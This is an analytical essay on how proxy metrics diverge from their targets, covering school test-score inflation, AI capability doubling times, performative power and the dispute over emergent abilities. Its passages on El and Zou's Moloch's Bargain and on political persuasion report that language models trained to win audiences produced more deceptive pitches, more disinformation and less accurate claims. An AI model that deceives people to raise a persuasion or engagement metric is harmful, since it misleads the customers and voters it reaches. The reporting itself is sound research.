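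Several states had built their own accountability systems in the 1990s, so their schools were already under pressure when the federal No Child Left Behind Act took effect in 2002. The Act therefore does not mark a single starting date for the whole country. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) notes that accountability systems often involve many actors and many scores at several levels. Each of these can have its own starting date.

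Even a precise legal date may be the wrong starting point. *Adapting to accountability* explains inflated scores by whether educators feel substantial pressure to raise them, and treats the particular rewards and sanctions, and even their existence, as unimportant. On that account, elapsed time would be counted from when teachers begin to worry about scores. That date could be years before the first sanction, and no statute records it.

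### Kentucky's two tests

Schools are a good case for studying elapsed time because the United States has a second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), that nobody has much reason to prepare for. It tests samples of pupils and attaches no consequences to the results. When gains on a high-stakes test outpace gains on a low-stakes one, researchers call this *score inflation*. If NAEP measures the target reasonably well, score inflation is the same as divergence.

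Kentucky began using a test called KIRIS in 1992 and rewarded or sanctioned schools according to their progress on it. In a 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the improvement was real learning. The starkest case was fourth-grade reading, where scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP between 1992 and 1994.

*Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) gives the state's mathematics index for every year.

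| Year | Grades 4 and 5 | Grades 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| 1993 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| 1994 | 34.2 | 31.4 |
| 1995 | 41.8 | 48.9 |
| 1996 | 38.9 | 47.3 |
| 1997 | 44.8 | 53.8 |
| 1998 | 44.4 | 51.4 |

In both columns, about 90% of the six-year rise had happened by 1995. This early surge and later plateau may partly reflect a change in Kentucky's index, which included portfolios of pupils' work in 1993 and 1994 but not from 1995. The largest jump in grades 7 and 8 came in 1995, the year of the change. In the younger grades the largest jump came in 1994, so the change cannot explain the whole surge.

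Teachers' accounts are consistent with an early surge in scores. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers attributed their schools' first gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Pupils and teachers can become familiar with a format only once, so gains from this source should come early and then run out.

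Kentucky students took the NAEP mathematics test in 1992 and 1996. The share of fourth graders who reached the proficient level rose from 5% to 14% on KIRIS but only from 13% to 16% on NAEP. Among eighth graders, it rose from 13% to 28% on KIRIS and from 14% to 16% on NAEP. Neither NAEP gain was statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for Maine, whose test had lower stakes because the state used it mainly to inform schools and the public. They report Maine's gains in standard deviations but Kentucky's in Cohen's h, which compares percentages. Kentucky's percentages also convert into standard deviations if its scores were normally distributed with a constant spread and the standard for proficiency stayed equally hard.

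| State and grade | Gain on state test, 1992–96 | Gain on NAEP, 1992–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Maine, grade 4 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Maine, grade 8 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The divergence is about 0.45 standard deviations in both of Kentucky's grades, compared with 0.36 and 0.18 in Maine. (In the original units, Kentucky's fourth-grade gap of 0.24 looks smaller than Maine's.) Both states are at the same point on a time axis, four years after 1992, but their stakes and gaps differ. Two states can't establish that the stakes caused the difference in gaps, but a plot against years can't represent an effect of stakes at all.

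### Four years in Texas

Pupils had to pass TAAS, the state test, to graduate from high school, and their scores counted in the evaluation of teachers and principals. Klein and colleagues compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998, the only one of their comparisons in which the state and national tests cover the same years. Gains on TAAS ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations across racial and ethnic groups. On NAEP, the national test, they were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. After four years, gains on the two tests therefore differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

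In mathematics, the researchers had to compare TAAS gains for 1994–98 with NAEP gains for 1992–96. The TAAS gains were much larger, but half of the NAEP period came before TAAS was fully implemented. If scores surge in the first years of a program and then level off, subtracting one gain from the other mixes different stages of that pattern.

Another RAND team had praised Texas's NAEP results a few months earlier, but Klein and colleagues found that the state's gains clearly beat the nation's only in fourth-grade mathematics. Education Next, an education policy journal, covered the dispute as "RAND versus RAND". The dispute matters less than it seems to for the divergence between TAAS and NAEP gains, because Texas pupils could have learned more than pupils elsewhere and still have gained much less than their TAAS scores suggested.

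A more serious doubt is whether the two tests measure the same thing. Jacob (2007) checked this in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* using results for individual questions. Differences in the skills tested and question formats explained why fourth graders improved more on TAAS than on NAEP, but they did not explain the trend for eighth graders. Part of the fourth-grade gap may therefore be real learning of a narrower set of skills. Such learning counts as divergence if the target is "mathematics and reading", but not if it is "what TAAS covers".

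### Surge, steady widening or sawtooth

Kentucky's gap of about 0.45 after four years could have grown steadily by 0.11 a year, jumped to 0.4 in two years and then changed little, or risen to 0.6 and then partly shrunk. The NAEP data provide only one gap per subject and grade in each state, which isn't enough to tell these paths apart. The yearly KIRIS scores aren't enough either, because they measure only the proxy metric.

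A Center on Education Policy study covering more states found that scores leveled off in some, but that trends were as likely to keep rising or to fall, according to Education Week's *Study Says 'Plateau Effect' Not Pervasive* (2009). This contradicts Koretz's description of the plateau as "pretty much universal". The test itself can also cause a plateau, because pupils near the maximum score have almost no room to improve. In 20 Texas schools that Klein and colleagues studied, 7% of pupils answered 95% of the TAAS reading questions correctly.

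Some evidence also suggests that the gap widens steadily. Bruce Fuller, a professor of education at Berkeley, told Education Week that the gains in state scores generally hadn't appeared on measures such as NAEP. Where state scores kept rising and NAEP scores did not, the gap must have kept growing. In Education Next, Dee and Jacob describe work by Fuller and colleagues documenting a growing disparity between the two kinds of test after No Child Left Behind. They also cite a study by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, in which NAEP mathematics scores grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability. The target can therefore improve while the gap widens. The 2009 version of Jacob's paper found considerable score inflation in several states with different testing systems, so the gap isn't limited to KIRIS or TAAS.

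In a third pattern, the sawtooth, scores drop when a new test replaces the old one and climb again as schools get used to it. Newton's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?* examines this pattern in England, where syllabuses and exams change from time to time. Fuller suggested a related explanation for the American results: scores may keep climbing mainly in states that rarely change their tests. On this account, elapsed time should be counted from when officials introduced the current test, even if the incentives did not change then.

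Lee and colleagues' results don't fit the sawtooth well. Kentucky and Maine both dropped multiple-choice questions in these years, a bigger format change than NAEP made. If new formats lower scores, gains should have been smaller on the state tests than on NAEP, but they were several times larger in three of the four comparisons and about twice as large in the other. Something else, perhaps the stakes, must have outweighed any drop.

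The early surge is best supported for *scores* on a new high-stakes test, with evidence from Kentucky's index and from Chicago. The evidence shows that the gap between scores and learning can reach several tenths of a standard deviation within four years, but not how the gap grew over that time.

### S-shaped diffusion

Time can also mislead when incentives are constant, because new methods take time to spread. Suppose schools learn a test-preparation technique from schools that already use it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few schools to copy, fastest when half have adopted, and slow at the end because few are left to convince. If a is the fraction of schools using the technique, the simplest model of this process is

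da/dt = ra(1 − a),

where r sets the speed. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic. (Constant selection in favour of high-scoring firms produces the same shape.)

With r = 1 per year, a share of 1% grows to 2.7% in a year. Midway through adoption, the share grows from 38% to 62% in a year, a gain 14 times as large. If the divergence is proportional to the share of schools using the technique, its plot against time will be S-shaped even though each additional school adds the same amount to it. Effects that lag behind adoption shift the curve to the right. Petrol margins in Germany, for example, took about a year to rise measurably.

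A few early readings can't show where a logistic curve will level off. If the curve starts at 1% and reaches 6.9% after two years, exponential growth from the same start and at the same initial rate reaches 7.4%, a difference few surveys could detect. After four years the logistic curve is at 36% and the exponential one at 55%. After five years the exponential forecast is above 100%.

The Kentucky series for grades 7 and 8 is roughly S-shaped, with a flat first year, a steep rise and a plateau. The spread of test preparation would explain this shape, but so would a change in the index in 1995, and seven data points are too few to choose between the two explanations.

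### A clock for fast-changing AI

The logistic curve assumes that the technique stays the same while it spreads. AI models improve so quickly that the optimizers can be very different in two years with the same adoption and incentives.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then increased. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for the period since 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,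 Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a calendar year | Growth in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 185 days | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| 135 days | 2.7 | 6.5 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times |

One way to correct for the change in pace is to measure elapsed time in doublings instead of years. A calendar year at the latest pace then counts as almost two years at the 2019–2025 pace. Suppose an online shop uses the newest AI model to rewrite its product pages for clicks, and the gap between clicks and customer satisfaction widens by 0.05 standard deviations with each doubling. The gap widens by about 0.09 standard deviations a year at the older pace and about 0.17 at the newer one. The shop therefore appears to have started pushing twice as hard when the gap is plotted against calendar years, even though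 the plot against doublings is a straight line.

This correction makes sense only for users who adopt new models. A petrol station that installed pricing software in 2017 and never updated it has the same optimizer every year. Even for the shop, the horizon measures what the model can do, and the owner might not ask a better model to do any more than the old one did.

Doublings aren't equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time people take, so doublings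 are a more consistent unit for recent models than for earlier ones whose horizons were within that range.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters less when the horizons are used as a clock, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves every date by the same 1.2 doublings and leaves the intervals between dates unchanged. However, the check couldn't rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

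A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest doubling rate. A constant lag of that size would not change the clock's rate, but OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation, so a clock for work inside companies would have to run more slowly than METR's.

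Other measures of AI progress give different corrections. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A doubling time of 3.6 months is a speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.7 times over Greenblatt's figures for 2024 and 2025. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate in detail, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

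### Changes in the target, the metric and the rules

Even a corrected measure of elapsed time is reliable only if the proxy metric and the target keep their meaning, and over several years they often don't. Between 1992 and 1996, NAEP cut the share of fourth-grade mathematics questions on numbers from 45% to 40% and raised the share on algebra from 10% to 15%, to follow new national standards. A school that changed its teaching in the same way could do better on NAEP even if its pupils knew no more mathematics overall.

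The pupils who take the test can change too. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that, over time, Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from testing, held more pupils back a grade, and had more pupils drop out. These changes raise average scores without anyone learning more, so even the small NAEP gains may be larger than the real gains in learning.

Redefining a metric can affect its measured trend. When Maine changed its test format in 1995, it held that year's average scores at their 1994 level. The fourth-grade mathematics average was therefore 285 in both years, then rose to 330 in 1996. That one-year rise made up three quarters of the four-year gain.

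States try to keep scores comparable by including some of the same questions in consecutive years. Maine's 1992 and 1996 tests had no questions in common, so only a chain of four yearly links connects them, whereas NAEP linked the two years directly. If the errors in the links are independent and equally large, the error over four years is twice the error of one link. A long state series therefore becomes less certain with every year, which makes the shape of the curve harder to see.

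Officials also respond to the results, which changes the pressure. In 1998, reviewers of Kentucky's system, KIRIS, urged the state to lengthen its reward cycle, which would have made teachers wait at least two years for bonuses, as Education Week (1998) reported. The reviewers wrote that they would otherwise be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions". Kentucky discontinued KIRIS that year. If officials tend to weaken or replace an incentive once its scores look inflated, a gap may stop growing only because they stepped in, not because schools ran out of ways to raise scores.

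## Measuring pressure by its effect on the metric and on behaviour

Years, computing power and numbers of agents can all increase without changing the metric. An analyst can avoid this problem by measuring results directly, most simply as the rise in the proxy metric itself, which Gao and colleagues used as an axis in the laboratory. By this measure, a platform whose users click 5% more than they otherwise would is under more pressure than one whose users click 2% more. The measure requires only the average of the baseline, whereas a count of bits requires its whole distribution.

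*Performative power* instead measures the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by changing its algorithm.

### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over audiences, then measured both the gain and some of the harm. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each experiment had four steps:

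1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different life stories. Each "person" commented on the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained model competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception or disinformation.

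The proxy metric is the trained model's win rate, so a gain of 6 points means that the simulated audience preferred its messages 56% of the time. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from a trained Llama model and one from its untrained version. These people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the two engagement figures come from the same trained model. The model that gained 6.3 points in sales produced 5.7% more deceptive pitches, and the one that gained 4.9 points in elections produced 26.2% more disinformation.

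Harm per point of proxy gain therefore has to come from matched results. The table gives them for the models trained with text feedback.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after | Extra flagged messages per 1,000, per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 6.9 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 0.5 |
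| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.0 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 2.7 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | 4.2 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −9.3 |

Llama's disinformation on social media fell as its engagement rose, so even the sign of the effect varies. The high figure for Qwen in sales comes from dividing by a gain close to zero. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is large partly because Qwen started with so little. For each point gained, training Qwen for elections added slightly more flagged messages than training it for social media.

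The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is also fragile. GPT-4o checked each set of Llama's sales pitches three times. In two of the checks, it flagged about 26 of the 1,024 pitches both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other check, in which the count rose from 18 to 28. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much more reliable, because all three checks gave nearly the same figures.

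These results don't show how behaviour changed as the win rate rose, because El and Zou tested each model only before training and once after it. Disinformation, for example, could have risen steadily with the win rate, jumped near the end, or peaked and started to fall. The two training methods provide two end points for each model, but they are different procedures, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of more of the same training. In sales, the Llama model with the slightly larger gain was the less deceptive of the two. To trace the relationship, someone would have to save each model at many stages of training and test every version.

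The same gain can also come with different amounts of harm. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age and income. The average election gain from text feedback rose from 4.0 to 6.0 points, but the average change in election disinformation, across both models and both methods, fell from a 25% increase to zero.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared many more conditions, with real audiences, in three experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The proxy metric was how far a conversation moved people's opinions, compared with a control group. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

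Their results show that a result measure can separate cases that an input measure treats as equal. The researchers assume that two versions of GPT-4o took equal computing power to train, yet one moved opinions by 8.6 percentage points and the other by 11.8. But where a case falls on a persuasion axis depends on when researchers measure the effect. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, only 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

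### A correlation that arithmetic creates

Plotting divergence against proxy gain causes a problem because proxy gain appears on both axes. If x is the gain in the proxy metric and y is the gain in the target, divergence is x − y. When the target doesn't change, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1, whatever the schools or companies did. If x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between divergence and proxy gain is still 1/√2, or about 0.71.

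Measurement error can create a correlation between proxy gains and divergence even where there is no divergence. Suppose learning and test scores rise by exactly the same amount in every school district, and these true gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 across districts. An analyst measures both gains with independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 0.1. A district with a large positive error in its test scores then appears to have both a large proxy gain and a large divergence. Across many districts, the correlation between measured proxy gain and measured divergence is 0.5.

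Plotting the target alone against the proxy gain avoids the circularity. If both use the same scale, a diagonal line marks equal gains, and a point's divergence is its vertical distance below that line. Overoptimization appears as a falling curve. El and Zou's comparison avoids the circularity this way, because they measured deception separately from the win rate.

Plotting the target alone doesn't remove the effect of measurement error. In the district example, the fitted line would have a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, because errors spread the districts out along the horizontal axis. Testing more pupils in each district reduces this distortion, and an analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct for it.

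Online platforms sometimes continue an experiment long enough to compare early and later results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected such cases in a workshop with 26 experts. Facebook had left a random group of users without some of the filters that demote low-quality posts. The filters against clickbait and pages full of ads mattered most. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

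Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare and that publications make them look more common than they are because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. Facebook's reversal took somewhere between one month and two years, so a two-month comparison could have missed it. Long-term activity is also a business goal, and an addictive feed could raise it without benefiting users.

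### How far a company could change behaviour

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define their measure as

power = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what that user would do if the company took action f. The function dist gives the distance between the two behaviours, E averages over chance, and the sum covers all users. The maximum is over a list of actions the company could take.

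Suppose a video platform has two users who each watch for an hour a day. One possible change to its recommendations would add 10 minutes to each user's viewing. Another would add 30 minutes for one user and take 30 away from the other. If these are the only options, the platform's performative power is 30 minutes, because the second change would shift each user's viewing by that much. An axis showing the gain in total watch time would put that change at zero.

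Regulators often measure a company's power by its market share or by how far its prices exceed its costs. A free video service has no price to compare, and its market share depends on whether television and games count as competitors. Performative power avoids the need to decide which services compete because it uses only the observed response of users. Hardt and colleagues argue that it would reflect a competitor's influence even if the regulator had overlooked that competitor. The analyst still has to choose a population, a behaviour, a distance measure and a list of actions, and adding actions to the list can raise the result but never lower it.

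The maximum also makes performative power a measure of the capacity to steer people, whether or not the company uses it. A platform that could add 30 minutes to everyone's viewing has the same power even if it leaves its recommendations unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that analysts can also apply the measure in retrospect, to something the company did. It then measures steering that took place, but analysts again need a baseline for what users would have done otherwise.

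Low power doesn't imply low optimization pressure either. A company can make better predictions by *learning* from data how people behave, or by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the prediction error of a company that also steers is at most 4LP lower than that of one that only learns, where P is the company's performative power and L is how sensitive its error is to changes in behaviour. A company with no power therefore gains nothing from steering, but it can still put enormous effort into learning.

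Power is also not the same as harm, as Hardt and colleagues stress. Moving people towards clickbait can involve the same distance as moving them away from it.

### Rearranging Google's results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured part of this capacity for search engines without the companies' help. Their browser extension, Powermeter, can rearrange a page of search results before the user sees it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid ads and shopping boxes. The researchers recorded clicks from about 57,000 searches, almost all on Google, by 85 volunteers over five months.

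Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44%, though the paper's introduction gives 42%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by 63%.

The researchers estimated the effect of ads and shopping boxes by hiding them on some pages and comparing those pages with ordinary ones. The comparison covers only searches that normally show a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total.

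| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, ads and box added | 66% |

The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On these pages, the first result lost slightly more clicks when it was moved down than when ads and a box were added, so the two losses add up to at least 88%. The combined loss was only 66%, because a click that has already gone to an ad can't be lost again. If each change removes 44% of the remaining clicks, the combined loss would be 1 − 0.56², or 69%, which is close to the measured figure.

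These figures are lower bounds on Google's power to redirect clicks, at least for this group of users, since Google could rearrange its pages more drastically. But they measure how users responded to occasional changes that they probably didn't notice. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users at first worked harder to complete the same searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A search engine that kept redirecting clicks could therefore lose some of its power to do so.

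The experiment also bears on the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had demoted rival price-comparison sites in its search results and displayed its own service prominently. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much of a rival's traffic such changes could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the rival's visitors come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They take the average loss to be 0.8 × 66%, because the second result probably loses less than the first. This gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30% of the site's traffic.

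### Adding up many companies

An analyst can use the same reasoning to express a company's power over a whole society. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if a platform reaches a fraction α of a population, its power over the whole population is at least α times its power over its own users. Adding the results for every company gives a correct total only in special cases.

Adding up the companies' separate effects gives their combined effect if each person uses one company, chosen at random, and all the companies are alike. If a monopoly could change average viewing by 30 minutes a day, each of ten such companies could change it by 3 minutes, and together they could change it by 30.

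When companies compete more directly, the sum can be far too low. Hardt and colleagues analyse two identical companies that accept or reject applicants. The applicants improve their applications just enough to pass the lower of the two cut-offs. Competition pushes both cut-offs down to the lowest level at which the companies don't lose money. If one company then raises its cut-off, applicants simply go to the other, so each company has zero power. But if both raised their cut-offs together, applicants would have to change what they do. A real example is the German petrol stations that raised their margins only once both had pricing software.

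The sum can also be too high. If one app can add 20 minutes to a person's daily screen time and another can remove 20, their powers sum to 40 minutes, but using both at once leaves screen time unchanged.

Adding up gains in the proxy metric has a similar problem when one side's gain is another's loss. By El and Zou's figures, a candidate using the trained Llama model would gain about 5 points against a rival using the untrained one. If both used the trained model, neither would gain, so the total proxy gain would be zero even though this case would produce the most disinformation.

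A sounder approach is to treat all the companies as one actor and measure the effect of changing their algorithms together. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on a small scale with a browser extension that can change what people see on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned users to one of several new ranking algorithms or to a control group, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. Such an experiment measures how one person's use of the three platforms changes, including any shift between them. It can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because the people who write the posts are still writing for the old algorithms.

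## How the choice of axis makes a curve look smooth or abrupt

Plotting the same events against years, computing power or adoption share produces curves of different shapes. Part of the difference is purely mathematical and follows from the chain rule in calculus.

Let y be the divergence and x a measure of optimization pressure, with y = f(x). Another analyst prefers a measure u, where x = g(u). The slope of the second analyst's curve is

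dy/du = f′(x) · g′(u),

which is the original slope multiplied by how fast x rises with u. Suppose the gap between scores and learning grows by 0.01 standard deviations for each extra weekly hour of test practice. If schools add two hours a year, the gap grows by 0.02 a year, and if they add ten, it grows by 0.1 a year. The curve against years is then five times as steep, although an hour of practice has the same effect as before.

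The curvature changes too:

d²y/du² = f″(x) · g′(u)² + f′(x) · g″(u).

A straight line in x has f″ = 0, but the same data plotted against u will bend wherever g bends. The axis, as well as the events, therefore determines where a curve becomes steep and how wide the steep part is.

Other features stay the same under any *change of axis*, meaning any replotting in which g is continuous and always increasing. This moves the points left or right without changing their order or heights. A peak may move sideways, as the best-of-n peak did, but its height stays the same. If the target decreases along one axis, it decreases along all of them, and events happen in the same order. A jump remains a jump, because stretching the axis doesn't add points at the heights the curve skips.

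### One history on four axes

In an invented example, the share s of firms using some technology follows the logistic curve s = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − 5))), where t is time in years. Divergence equals s², as it would if harm arose only where two randomly paired neighbours both used the technology. The computing power used on the metric doubles every year.

| Year | Adoption share | Computing (year 0 = 1) | Position on a linear computing axis | Divergence |
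|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4 | 0.4% | 0.002 |
| 4 | 27% | 16 | 1.6% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 50% | 32 | 3.1% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 73% | 64 | 6.3% | 0.53 |
| 8 | 95% | 256 | 25% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 99% | 1,024 | 100% | 0.99 |

Divergence plotted against adoption share is a parabola that keeps getting steeper. Plotted against years, it is an S-curve that starts and finishes slowly. A logarithmic computing axis gives the same S because computing doubles exactly once a year. On a linear computing axis, divergence is nearly complete a quarter of the way along, and the rest of the curve is almost flat.

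The next table shows how three common summaries of a curve depend on the axis.

| Axis | Part of the axis on which divergence goes from 0.1 to 0.9 | Year in which the curve is steepest | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption share | 63% | 10 | 0.33 |
| Years, or the logarithm of computing | 37% | 5.7 | 0.40 |
| Computing, linear | 22% | 4.7 | 0.89 |

An analyst who calls the steepest point the tipping point would date it to year 4.7, year 5.7 or year 10, depending on the axis. The average height matters because researchers sometimes use it to summarize a whole learning curve in one number. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes how they choose a number of sample sizes and average the performance at those sizes. Sizes spaced evenly on a linear axis will give a different average from sizes that double each time.

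### What a ranking can support

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. An *ordinal* scale records only an order, so any relabelling that keeps the order loses nothing. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal, with each mineral scratching the ones below it. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length, also has a true zero.

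An ordinal measure of pressure is enough to show that the target rose and then fell as pressure increased. Showing that divergence accelerated requires an interval scale, because the analyst has to compare equal steps of pressure. Showing that twice the pressure produced twice the gap requires a ratio scale.

Years and arithmetic operations measure time and computing on ratio scales, but they don't necessarily measure pressure on one. A 20-centimetre mercury column is twice as high as a 10-centimetre one, but it doesn't indicate twice the temperature. Similarly, ten years of high-stakes testing is twice as long as five, but nobody has shown that it amounts to twice the pressure. Most of the candidate axes measure pressure on an ordinal scale at best, so the shape of a curve drawn on them needs further justification.

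### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued over a related question, whether language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test results against the computing used in training, on a logarithmic axis. On one arithmetic test, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

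The best-known objection concerned the vertical axis. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules made smooth progress look sudden. Language models write one token, or piece of text, at a time. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens meanwhile falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

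The chain rule also explains this effect. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the slope of q^r, the chance of completing r steps that each succeed with probability q, as r · q^(r−1). For five steps, the slope is 0.31 at q = 0.5 and 5 at q = 1, so the same small increase in q raises the chance of completing all five steps about 16 times as much near q = 1 as near q = 0.5. But q^r is a continuous function of q, so scoring whole answers can make a curve steep without creating a jump.

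More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Schaeffer and his co-authors also blamed small tests. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it can seem to have no ability. With more test questions, every GPT-3 model they tried scored above chance on two arithmetic tasks.

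Critics reply that the smoother score can be the wrong one. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11, where a count of wrong digits scores the answers 22 and 11 the same, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a partly correct answer doesn't help them.

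The same choice arises with social metrics. Suppose the average gap between scores and learning rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, and schools vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05. An inspectorate that counts only schools with a gap above 0.3 will find almost none when the average is 0.1, 2% at 0.2, 50% at 0.3 and 98% at 0.4. If employers stop trusting a school's grades once its gap reaches 0.3, the number of schools they distrust will rise suddenly even though the average gap grew evenly.

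Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (2023) objects that a logarithmic **horizontal axis** can also give a misleading impression of how two variables are related. For example, if accuracy rises by one percentage point per billion parameters, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 1%, 10% and 100%. These scores form a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis they curve upward, rising 9 points over the first half and 90 over the second.

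Wei answered by redrawing one of his plots on a linear axis, where the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained visible. He also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for instance, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

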